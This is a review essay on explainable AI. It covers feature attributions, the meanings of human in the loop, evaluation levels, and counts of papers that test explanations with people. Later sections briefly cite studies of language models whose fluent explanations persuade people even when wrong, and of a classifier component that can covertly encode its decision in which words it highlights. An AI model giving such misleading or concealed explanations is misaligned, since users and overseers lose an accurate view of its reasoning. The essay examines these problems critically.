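# Human-in-the-loop requirements in explainable AI, and the evidence that they are often missing

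## Explanations, their users and the meanings of human in the loop

Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods and systems that give people usable reasons for a model's output. Hospitals score patients for risk, banks screen loan applications and courts consult forecasts of reoffending. The people who act on these outputs or are affected by them may want to understand, check or contest them. Early medical expert systems such as MYCIN applied written rules and recorded their steps, and this record served as the explanation. *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain* (Prentzas, Kakas and Pattichis, 2023) reports that practitioners rejected most of these systems because they did not find the explanations acceptable.

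Most current systems have no written rules to trace. A developer chooses a mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure tunes those numbers until the outputs fit the outcomes of past cases. The result is a function f that turns an input x, such as a patient's test results, into an output f(x), such as a risk. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says such a function may be a "black box" because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes in more than 130 factors but not the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to factor that in themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know they need to.

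Many models need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of sorting mail by postal code. They attribute the need for explanation to "incompleteness", meaning that the formal problem leaves out something people care about. A clinical system might optimize cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment. An explanation can help someone notice this omission, though presumably only if they know enough about patients to recognize it.

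### Kinds of explanation

One option is an inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a points score, which a person can read directly. Rudin gives an example that predicts rearrest from three if-then rules about age and past crimes and is as accurate as COMPAS. The other option is to keep a black-box model and compute a post-hoc explanation after training.

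Rudin opposes post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, so a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. It may also reproduce the model's outputs by a different method. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the US data, so a simple stand-in model could reproduce a recidivism score by using race even if the original model does not. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, acknowledge the risk of unfaithful explanations but think it depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone diagnosing a fault may need the causal chain, but approximate rules may be enough for someone who only wants to anticipate the system's behavior. The case for post-hoc explanations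 also depends largely on whether an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Rudin argues that one usually does, and her case is strongest for tabular data with meaningful columns, which includes much hospital and court data.

The most common post-hoc explanation is the feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the prediction. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the shares. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between a base value and the actual prediction among the inputs. For images, the attribution usually appears as a saliency map, a heatmap of the regions that influenced the output. The map doesn't show how the model used those regions. Rudin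 prints two maps for one photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the output to change. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned 3,000 more a year.

Explanations can also be local, covering a single case, or global, covering the model's overall behavior. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found that SHAP was the most common method, but that developers usually presented its results as a global ranking of features. A nurse can learn from such a ranking which measurements matter across thousands of patients, but nothing about an individual patient.

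### An invented example

Suppose a hospital model puts a ward patient's risk of deterioration at 28%, and a SHAP-style attribution comes with the score. The patient, the model and all the numbers are invented. (Lactate is a blood marker that tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen.)

| Item | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 |
| Lactate | +14 |
| Heart rate | +6 |
| Age | −2 |
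| Predicted risk | 28 |

The column adds up because Lundberg and Lee require it to. Under the condition they call local accuracy, the base value φ₀ and the contributions φ₁ to φ_M of the M inputs must sum to the prediction:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M, here 10 + 14 + 6 − 2 = 28.

The base value is the model's expected prediction when none of the inputs are known. SHAP then adds the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. Order matters when inputs interact. For example, lactate might add 12 points if it comes before heart rate and 16 if it comes after, because a high lactate is more alarming in a patient whose heart is already racing. Heart rate adds 4 points before lactate and 8 after. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which gives lactate 14 and heart rate 6. Age subtracts 2 points in any order. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other division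 satisfies local accuracy and two further conditions: an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model makes that input count for more.

The proof assumes that someone has decided what an "absent" input means. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that every study should answer, among other questions, "Compared to what?" If the 10% baseline is the ward average, this patient's 28% looks bad, but against intensive care patients averaging 35%, the same patient's contributions would have to sum to −7. Two standard ways of filling in absent inputs also agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, which lactate and heart rate in a sick patient are unlikely to be. It is therefore unsurprising that methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison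 of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

They also warn against reading an attribution as cause and effect. The +14 describes how the model calculated its score, so lowering the lactate would not necessarily take 14 points off the patient's risk.

### What a nurse, a developer and a patient would ask

Liao and Varshney list five groups who want explanations: developers, managers deciding whether to adopt a system, people who make decisions with it, people its outputs affect, and regulators. Two other categories overlap with these groups. End users act on the output in their work or life, and domain experts have professional knowledge of the field. A ward nurse is both, while a patient is an end user, usually without clinical training. A retired specialist paid to label records is a domain expert who will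 never use the system.

Liao and collaborators interviewed 20 designers, collected more than 50 questions that users ask of AI systems, and sorted them into nine categories. Feature attributions address only one of these categories, "Why this prediction?" The others include why the system did not give a different output, what would change the output, how well the system performs, what data went into it, and what one can do with the output.

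The nurse wants to know whether to go to the bedside now and what to do there. The attribution helps somewhat by pointing to lactate, but it doesn't show whether the lactate is rising or falling, whether a fast heart rate is normal for this patient, or how certain the 28% is. Clinicians raise similar points in interviews. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven nurses and seven doctors in Australian intensive care. Ten of the 14 mentioned actionable data such as trends in vital signs, nine mentioned the patient's history and other context, and six mentioned the level of certainty or possible bias.

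Nurses and doctors also do not always want the same things from a prediction model. For *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors who work with a deterioration score at two Brisbane hospitals. The doctors would have preferred a probability to a score that seemed arbitrary, while the nurses cared more about what each score required them to do. Samples this small can show that a need exists but not how common it is.

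A developer looking at the same 28% wants to know whether the model works. Staff may order a lactate test only for patients who already look ill, in which case having the test indicates risk as much as the result does. Or the reading may have been missing and the software filled in an average. A single attribution might make the developer suspect one of these problems, but checking requires the training data and the error rates over many patients. A developer would also worry if a second attribution method ranked heart rate first. Rahman and colleagues showed clinicians that sort of disagreement, and the clinicians didn't mind it much as long as the alert was right. However, every alert in the exercise was right, so they may be less tolerant of disagreement when there are false alarms.

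The patient might ask who checks the number, how often it is wrong and what would lower it. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, a 2024 survey, respondents wanted to know when and why their carers used AI, how accurate it was and which risk factors drove a decision. The 42 patients in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025) also wanted information about oversight. The table of contributions covers only the risk factors. Patients in *A qualitative Interview Study Investigating Patient, Health Professional, and Developer Perspectives* (2025) generally wanted to see every factor, including those they could not change, but they may not understand labels taken from the record system, such as "thyroid preparations".

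### In design, in testing, in operation

"Human in the loop" can mean that somebody put such questions to nurses or patients before building the system, but it has many other meanings. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, note that the phrase covers both an annotator who labels examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Emamirad, Omran and colleagues (2023), in *A System's Approach Taxonomy for User-Centred XAI*, use it for users' part in training a model, designing its explanations and making sense of them. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to a system's whole life, from requirements to governance.

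In explainable AI, "human in the loop" can mean three things. In design, the human helps decide what the system explains and how. In testing, the human sees or uses the explanations while researchers record what that person understands, decides or thinks. In operation, the human approves, overrides or otherwise handles the running system's outputs.

Legal duties of human oversight mostly concern a system's operation, where Baum and Laux usefully distinguish two human roles. A nurse is "in the loop" if the hospital's emergency team sets out only after the nurse confirms the alert, and "on the loop" if the system pages the team unless the nurse cancels. These definitions cover the running system and set aside the provider's design choices, so a nurse can be fully in the loop even if no nurse saw the explanation before launch.

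Other researchers doubt that the phrase accurately describes how systems operate. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue that in many systems given this label, the person is in control and the AI only assists, and that evaluations focus on the model and neglect the expert. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think the phrase often serves to make a system look safe. They advise readers to ask whether the human takes part in training or in decision-making, and what evidence there is of any effect. This is good advice, but for explanations, readers also need to ask whether the people who receive an explanation helped decide what it shows.

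A system can have one kind of involvement without the others. Clinicians may approve every output without ever having been asked what the explanation should contain, or nurses may have designed the whole screen for a system that then pages the emergency team by itself. In the Brisbane hospitals studied by Blythe and colleagues, nurses are heavily involved in operation. When a patient's score passes a set threshold, the nurse must examine the patient and, depending on severity, notify a doctor. Yet nurses complained that, despite training, nobody at the hospital seemed to understand how the system produced its scores. The study is evidence that nurses had to act on scores they did not understand, but it did not look into who had designed the score, so it cannot show whether clinicians were consulted.

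### Five points of involvement

"Users were involved" can mean that nurses picked the colors or that their objections changed the model. The claim is more exact if it specifies at which of five points users were involved.

| Point | What users do | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Stating needs | Tell or show developers which questions they have | Nurses want to know whether lactate is rising |
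| Supplying knowledge | Contribute facts about the field to the model or the explanation | A doctor explains which drugs slow the heart and so hide a warning sign |
| Shaping the display | Help to choose form, wording and timing | Patients replace "lactate +14" with a plain sentence |
| Testing the explanation | Use it on cases while researchers record the result | Nurses assess patients with and without it |
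| Correcting the system | Report or change what is wrong, with an effect on later outputs | A nurse marks a reading as a laboratory error and the score updates |

Users can find it hard to say what explanations they need. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a working system that predicted the risk of cerebral palsy from videos of infants. Its developers asked clinicians what explanations they would need to trust it. The clinicians could not say, even when shown mock-ups, and some found the exercise an interruption. So the developers got permission to try the system on ten infants and listened for the questions that came up. An interview held before anyone has used a system may therefore miss much of what its users will later want to know.

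Developers can build domain knowledge directly into a model. Rudin describes models constrained so that the predicted risk can only rise as a given input rises, or so that they favor the variables experts consider important. Developers also have choices about what an explanation displays. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) used two ways of explaining one patient's predicted cancer risk, both of which look like a short list of factors with numbers. The numbers show either how much each feature contributes to the difference from a baseline patient or how the prediction would change if the feature changed.

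Wilson and colleagues argue that the word "loop" fits only systems that keep learning from human feedback. They add that such systems are far from deployment in consequential settings, and that a learning loop is not designed to provide oversight.

### Three levels of evaluation

The fourth point, testing, covers studies of very unequal weight. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels.

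Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing real tasks. Nurses would care for patients with and without the attribution, and researchers would compare how soon they caught deterioration or how many false alarms they acted on. Doshi-Velez and Kim also include studies in which experts do a shortened version of the task. They suggest a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a human helps another human do the same task. This level of evaluation gives the strongest evidence but takes the most resources, because it requires time from busy people.

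Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people, often lay participants, on a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change. Someone with no medical training could learn from a few dozen attributions to guess the hospital model's score. That would show that the format is readable, but not that it helps a nurse on a night shift make better decisions.

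Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers instead use a formal measure as a stand-in for explanation quality, such as the number of features in the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when studies with people have already validated the kind of model being used, when a method is immature, or when an experiment on people would be unethical. They call the formal measure a proxy, which can be confusing because later authors use "proxy task" for the simplified tasks that people perform at the middle level.

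Results at one level may not hold at another. Liao and Varshney cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that proxy tasks can be misleading about how well explanations work in real decisions. One likely reason is that a participant whose whole task is to predict the model's output has to study the explanation, while a nurse with eight patients can make a decision without studying it.

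## The position papers and arguments behind the claim

In their 2023 survey, Emamirad and colleagues write that prior studies "confirm the lack of human-in-the-loop requirements in building XAI applications". Their only citation for this is *Working with Beliefs* (Chander, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a position paper from Fujitsu's American research laboratory published in the proceedings of a workshop on explainable smart systems (CEUR-WS volume 2068).

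Chander and colleagues draw on their work introducing AI to Fujitsu's business clients, not on a sample of systems or users. In their experience, the human in the loop was mainly an AI engineer. This left out system integration engineers, who fit the AI into a company's existing software, and the business staff who decide whether to adopt it. Fujitsu was also selling this kind of help. Slides that Chander (2018) made for the company end with a list of research services and an email address. The observation could still be right, and a firm with so many clients sees many AI projects, but readers cannot check how many fit the description.

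Chander and colleagues thought the wrong human was in the loop, and they were mostly concerned with people trying out a finished system. Emamirad and colleagues turned this into a claim about how developers build systems, and "confirm" is too strong a word for either version.

### The sales example

The paper's one example is about a real executive, the global head of sales at a large company, whom Chander and colleagues call Allison. She was trying out a system that predicted which sales contracts the company would win. When she asked how to win a larger share of them, the system answered that lower-priced contracts did better and showed graphs of won and lost contracts as the explanation.

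Allison didn't believe it. Some of the contracts were renewals, which are cheap and usually succeed, so they could make low prices seem to help. She had the system remove the renewals, but the result stayed the same. She then asked for the underlying data and checked one subset after another until she found that most contracts resembled renewals, though they weren't labeled as such. Among the rest, a lower price was no longer better.

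Chander and colleagues want four things from such a system. It should be accessible, so that Allison can question it without going through an AI engineer, and explainable, because she lacks the engineer's background. It should be interactive, so that she can edit the AI, perhaps by changing its data, until the AI or her own belief changes. It should also be tunable, with software that automatically finds settings end users can adjust. The example covers everything except tuning, which they say is in its early stages.

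The explanation alone did little for Allison. She made progress because she could supply her knowledge of renewals and use it to correct the system, which are two of the five points of involvement. But she also kept removing contracts until an unwelcome answer went away, and her final answer rests on a minority of the contracts. Chander and colleagues warn that business beliefs are "sticky" and that people scrutinize an AI less when it agrees with them. They give no later sales figures, so readers can't tell whether Allison corrected the AI or merely got it to agree with her.

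### The other citation, and a comparison of surveys

Emamirad and colleagues also write that engaging users early in design is "distinctively lacking in existing XAI efforts", citing *Explanation Perspectives from the Cognitive Sciences* (Srinivasan and Chander, 2020). Srinivasan and Chander had both worked on the Fujitsu paper, so the two citations are not independent. Their paper surveys cognitive science on what explanations are, what they are for and what makes them good or bad. Its abstract says that human-centric XAI requires understanding the needs of the person seeking the explanation, and it mentions a gap between XAI research and practical needs, but not early engagement. A review of cognitive science is also the wrong way to measure how often developers consult users.

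Emamirad and colleagues support the claim with their own comparison of 15 earlier surveys of XAI, in which they found only two that covered end users' needs, knowledge and context. They also rated 11 explanation methods and judged that eight were meant for experts, a group in which they include AI developers. This suggests that reviewers of the field have mostly sorted its methods by technique. It is weaker evidence about the underlying projects, since a survey could classify a method as "post-hoc, local" even if its developer had interviewed many end users.

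### Miller's account of explanation

The theoretical case is stronger than these citations. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and concludes that explanations are contrastive, selected and social.

"Contrastive" means that people ask why P happened rather than Q, and Miller calls Q the foil. He imagines a system that identifies arthropods from photographs. If a user asks why it labeled an image a spider and not a beetle, the answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If the user asks why not an octopus, which can also have eight legs, the answer is that the system only classifies arthropods. Neither answer would help with the other question, even though the label is the same.

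Miller describes explanations as selected, because people expect one or two causes out of a great many, and social, because the explainer adapts them to what the listener seems to know. He adds that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and that a statistical generalization explains little to them without a causal explanation.

The foil connects this theory to user involvement. A SHAP explanation has a built-in foil, the base value, so the contributions in the hospital example explain why the risk is 28% rather than 10%. The nurse may be asking why it is 28% when it was 12% this morning. A developer who doesn't know this will select the wrong causes. Miller thinks most XAI researchers rely on their own intuition about what a good explanation is, and he cites *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017), which reports a small scan of 23 papers. He also thinks the people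 who understand a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation is useful to a lay user.

However, Miller proposes that XAI build on social science, which is not the same as having nurses help with the design. A developer might learn the usual foils from published research, or let users name the foil, as in the spider dialogue. The theory shows that somebody has to find out what the recipients are asking, but it doesn't specify how. Miller also focuses on everyday explanations of particular events, so his account is less relevant to an engineer who wants to know how a model behaves in general.

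A related argument treats transparency as a relation between a system and a person. *Perspectives-Observer-Transparency* (2024) attributes this idea to the cyberneticist Ashby, who held that no real object is transparent in itself and that it becomes transparent through the observer's knowledge and experience. The Brisbane deterioration score, for example, was opaque to the nurses but presumably clear to whoever designed it. The paper calls Ashby's notion too broad to work with and adopts a narrower one, which partly concerns whether someone can take corrective action after interpreting the system. If transparency is a relation, developers who call a model transparent should have to specify who can understand it.

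### Methods ahead of foundations

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) make the most substantial recent case for the claim in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that researchers have kept inventing explanation methods without first settling what an explanation is, which properties it needs, how to evaluate it and what anyone should do with it. The paper grew partly out of a 2023 workshop on XAI in practice. Srinivas (2026) recalls in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that the organizers explicitly asked for applications and were surprised by how few they received.

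Unlike Chander and colleagues, they collected data, using a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from the 2023 to 2025 editions of three leading machine learning conferences. In 77% of the papers, the main contribution was a new method. Only 11% included a user study, and 11% formally defined their goal. The team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. Because the sample was so small, the true rate of agreement could be between about 70% and 96%, but even at 70%, papers with user studies and papers with formal definitions would each remain a minority.

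They also surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc explanation methods, most of them academics. Half had produced explanations for domain experts outside machine learning. Fifteen found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users, and the same number did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Yet 26 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. The team notes that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

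These figures support the claim about users only indirectly. A user study involves users at the fourth point, testing, and a paper without one may still draw on earlier work about what users need. Some of the papers without user studies also had no particular reason to run one. Moshkovitz and colleagues say their criticism is not aimed mainly at research on model internals that seeks scientific understanding. But 19% of the papers they counted were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations, and 31% were about concept-based explanations, which often do the same.

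They consider the objection that practice often precedes theory. Deep learning worked well before anyone could explain why, so perhaps XAI should also keep trying methods and let the foundations emerge. They answer that rising predictive accuracy clearly showed deep learning was making progress, and that XAI has no comparable measure. I don't see an easy rebuttal to this.

 For an explanation meant to help nurses, the obvious signal would be whether they do better with it.

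### Does research on model internals need users?

Someone who studies how a network works internally may be the only person who needs to understand the resulting explanation. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of methods that describe in words what parts of a language model respond to, notes that studies with people are less common in mechanistic interpretability than in neighboring fields. It suggests this is because labeling what a component does is difficult and expensive, and because the field has traditionally aimed for explanations that help experts find faults.

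This objection holds for research aimed at scientific understanding, but it is weaker for tools. An engineer who debugs a model with someone else's software is an end user of that software, and its makers can misjudge her needs just as they can misjudge a nurse's. The same survey states that the descriptions are ultimately for humans and that human judgment is essential for validating automated scores.

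### Persuasive and faithful explanations

A more serious objection is that involving users could make explanations worse. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which are made somewhat less accurate to suit the user. People tend to trust models that match their expectations. If a user's expectations are wrong, an explanation that repeats the error can score well in a test with that user. Herman expects publication to increase this bias, because researchers will copy whichever methods score best with people.

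One of Herman's proposals shows the trade-off in numbers. A developer could build the user's expectations into the objective that the explanation minimizes, by adding the term

C Σ (y_user − ŷ_expl)²,

where y_user is the output the user expects, ŷ_expl is the output the explanation implies, and C, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the user trusts their own judgment over the explanation. Suppose that the hospital model predicts 28%, the nurse expects 15% and C is 0.5. If the developer adds this term to an ordinary squared error for fidelity, the best explanation for this one patient minimizes (28 − e)² + 0.5(15 − e)², which gives e = 35.5/1.5, or about 24%. The nurse would get an explanation of a prediction that the model did not make. At least the compromise is explicit here. When a developer just keeps adjusting an explanation until nurses like it, nobody knows the size of C.

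In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people. They argue that people cannot tell whether it is also faithful to the model's actual reasoning, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Their worst case is a judge who believes a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a recidivism score.

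Better decisions do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. They conclude that human judgment should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, however, 15 of 34 respondents checked whether explanations were correct by comparing them with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility instead.

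The objection also applies to the Fujitsu paper. Chander and colleagues describe a "persuasion gap" between an AI's output and the user's beliefs, and they want the AI to close it with techniques from cognitive science, including some that do not appeal to reason. These techniques may help convince sales executives to accept AI, but using them is a bad idea when the AI is wrong.

Language models make the danger more of a practical concern because they can write fluent reasons for any output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which people often found such reasons persuasive even when the prediction was wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues, which found that adversarial explanations can be more persuasive than accurate ones. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites evidence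 that people who read a model's written reasoning fail to identify the causal links in it, as Jacovi and Goldberg would predict.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that language models' explanations of their own outputs help, on average, to predict their behavior. About 7% of explanations from frontier models were highly misleading, compared with about 15% from two small models. However, other language models made the predictions, so the experiment does not show that people would benefit equally.

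Herman also proposes separating the two jobs. A developer first produces the most faithful explanation the format allows, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, and evaluates it without people. The developer then cuts the tree to ten levels and adapts it to its readers, and only this second step needs testing with users. This division seems right, but it depends on being able to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes that as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

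Faithfulness isn't enough either. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg examine text classifiers in which one component selects some words and another predicts from those words alone. Researchers had considered the selected words a faithful explanation by construction, but the selecting component can make the decision itself and encode it in its selection, for instance by choosing words near the beginning of a text for one answer and near the end for another. To test this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate model to guess the classifiers' decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On a news dataset with four categories, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. This shows that nothing ruled out such a code, though it doesn't prove that the classifiers used one.

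A reader would naturally assume that the meaning of the highlighted words mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that developers should first identify how people will interpret an explanation and then build a system that behaves accordingly. They propose a system that bases its decision on the full text, then picks out supporting words and checks that those words alone lead to the same decision. Although they want to keep people out of judging faithfulness, they also give a strong reason to study people before designing anything. However, they compiled their own list of likely interpretations without asking any readers.

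### Where the requirement applies

Developers need to learn from the recipients of an explanation when someone other than the developer has to act on it or may want to contest the output, as with the hospital alert, a refused loan and Allison's sales forecasts. This requirement does not apply to a mail sorter that needs no explanation, or to a researcher studying a network out of scientific curiosity. Whether it applies depends on how people use an explanation, which can change over time. If a company presents a finding about a model's internals to a regulator as evidence of safety, the regulator becomes a recipient, with questions the original researcher may never have considered.

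Users of these systems have a legitimate role at all five points of involvement, but their approval cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. A nurse cannot tell from the screen whether lactate actually affected the score, so the developer has to test that separately.

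## Counts of published research across all fields

Several research groups have counted the XAI papers that involve people. Nearly all of them counted testing, the fourth of the five points of involvement. A user study is easy to spot in a paper, but a developer who talked to nurses before starting work may never mention it. The published shares range from 0.7% to 54%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the denominator.

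### Counts from 2017 to 2022

In a small early count for *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg reviewed the 23 items on a 2017 workshop's online reading list. They excluded one item, a survey of psychological research, and judged 17 of the other 22 to be about XAI. Three of those 17 were reviews or position papers with no method to evaluate. Of the remaining 14, four evaluated their explanations with data on human behavior.

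*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) overstates this result. It wrongly describes the 23 items as papers published at the workshop and wrongly states that none included any empirical testing. It also cites a 2021 review by Wells and Bednarz of 25 papers on XAI for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Seventeen of the 25 had no user testing.

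Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) made a much larger count in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They searched the titles of papers from 12 leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2020 for forms of "explain" and "interpret", and found 606 papers, 312 of which introduced an explanation method. Of those 312, 22% (about 69) included a user study, and 23% of those 69 (about 16) used domain experts as participants. Only about 5% of new methods were therefore tested with domain experts. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look reasonable.

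The share of papers with a user study stayed at around 20% each year, while the share with some quantitative evaluation rose slightly. The 12 conferences included none of the main ones in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. Nauta and colleagues also did not read appendices, where an author short of space might put a small user study. The 20% figure therefore covers only the main text of technical AI papers, and the rate for the whole field could be higher.

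Nauta and colleagues quote an older, lower figure from a 2018 survey of 381 papers, only 5% of which had evaluated their method and quantified its relevance. That figure covers evaluation of any kind, with or without people. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) repeats it immediately after a complaint that researchers seldom run user studies, so readers could easily mistake it for the share of papers with a user study.

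In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) collected only papers that had tested explanations with people. They found 97 from five years of nine AI and HCI conferences. The collection can't show how common user studies are, because they left out papers without one. It does give a minimum for how many exist, which is useful for checking the most striking count.

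### How Suh and colleagues arrived at 0.7%

Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory spent three months working with a professional librarian to refine a search of Scopus, a large database of papers and preprints. They then narrowed the results in four steps.

1. They looked for titles and abstracts that contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". This gave 18,254 papers.
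2. They kept those whose title or abstract also contained a term for testing with people, such as "user interview" or "human feedback". This left 253.
3. Three people with a background in XAI scored each of the 253. They set aside 16 as off topic, which left 237.
4. Of these, 128 had evaluated their method with people and 109 had not.

Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%, and dividing it by 237 gives 54%. The paper reports the second figure as 54% in one place and 56% in another.

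Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers. The 0.7% figure counts each of them as having no user study because its title and abstract did not match the second search. They also write that fewer than eight of every 1,000 XAI papers that do not explicitly mention humans provide validation. Their data cannot support this, since all 128 validated papers came from the group that did mention humans. MIT Lincoln Laboratory wrote on a news page that the team had reviewed more than 18,000 papers.

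The result therefore depends on how well the second search works, and that search is narrow. The printed search string requires "human", "human-subject", "user" or "end-user" to come immediately or almost immediately before one of seven terms: experiment, test, trial, evaluation, validation, feedback or interview. It does not include "study" or "participants". The search would miss an abstract that said "In a user study, 40 nurses assessed patients with and without our explanations" or "We interviewed 14 clinicians". It would also miss any paper that describes its user study only in the main text.

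Rong and colleagues used seven terms to find studies involving people: "user study", "participant", "human subject", "empirical study", "lab study", "user evaluation" and "human evaluation". Only the last two would match the Lincoln Laboratory paper's search string without other words in the abstract. "User study" is probably the most common of the seven, because it is the field's usual name for such work.

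The true share is therefore at least 0.7%, and probably much higher. The 97 papers that Rong and colleagues found came from only nine conferences. If the true total were close to 128, the rest of the literature would have added only a few dozen papers in a decade. This comparison is rough, because some of the 97 may not use the XAI terms in the first search. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger check, because it analyzed 607 XAI papers with user studies, almost five times as many as the Scopus search found. Those 607 would be 3.3% of 18,254, though the two collections may not overlap completely.

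Suh and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods with people. That is a fair point, since 7% would still be low, but the factor of ten is their guess at a generous margin, not a measurement. An error that large would mean the search missed about 1,150 of 1,280 such papers, which is quite possible because it left out the word "study".

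Reading a random sample of 300 of the 18,001 unread papers would take little work and would show roughly how many include a user study. If none did, the share among the unread papers would be below 1% with 95% confidence. If 30 did, the share would be around 10%. The original result was surprising enough to justify the effort, since Suh had expected a share of 30% to 40%, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

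The denominator includes papers that have no new explanation method to test. The first search matches any paper with "XAI" in its abstract, such as an engineer's paper applying SHAP to pump failures or a philosopher's paper on transparent AI. Suh and colleagues tried to correct for off-topic papers by assuming that they were as common among all 18,254 papers as among the 253 that mention testing with people, and the result stayed at about 0.7%. However, the 253 are a poor sample for this purpose because they are presumably more likely than the rest to contain something testable.

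### The same studies over different denominators

In the newest count, Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 11% of the papers they examined at three machine learning conferences claimed to conduct a user study "with real humans". They used a language model to classify the papers, and a paper's own description was enough for it to count. The rate ranged only from 8.6% to 11.4% across six editions of the conferences. They excluded HCI venues, where they note that user studies are more common.

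In an appendix, Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same procedure to papers published in 2025 at a computer vision conference and a computational linguistics conference, and found a rate between 19% and 20% at both. Both figures are uncertain because the appendix gives counts of 79 and 108 relevant papers, but no whole number out of 79 produces the printed 19.2%. The printed shares fit 5 papers out of 26 and 11 out of 56.

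| Count | Papers in the denominator | With people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Explainable AI* | 14 papers from a workshop's reading list | 4 | 29% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 papers on reinforcement learning | 8 | 32% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers that introduce a method, from 12 AI conferences | about 69 | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers with XAI terms | at least 128 | at least 0.7% |
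| Suh and colleagues | 237 of those that also mention testing with people | 128 | 54% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers from three machine learning conferences | about 66 | 11% |

The two counts differ too much to show whether the fall from 22% to 11% reflects a decline in user studies since 2020. Nauta and colleagues considered only papers that introduced a method, while almost a quarter of the papers in the 2026 count had a different main contribution. The earlier count also drew on more conferences. Two of its 12 were the vision and linguistics conferences from the 2026 appendix, where the recent rate is close to the old one. The figures do suggest that years of calls for more user studies have not produced an obvious increase at technical conferences.

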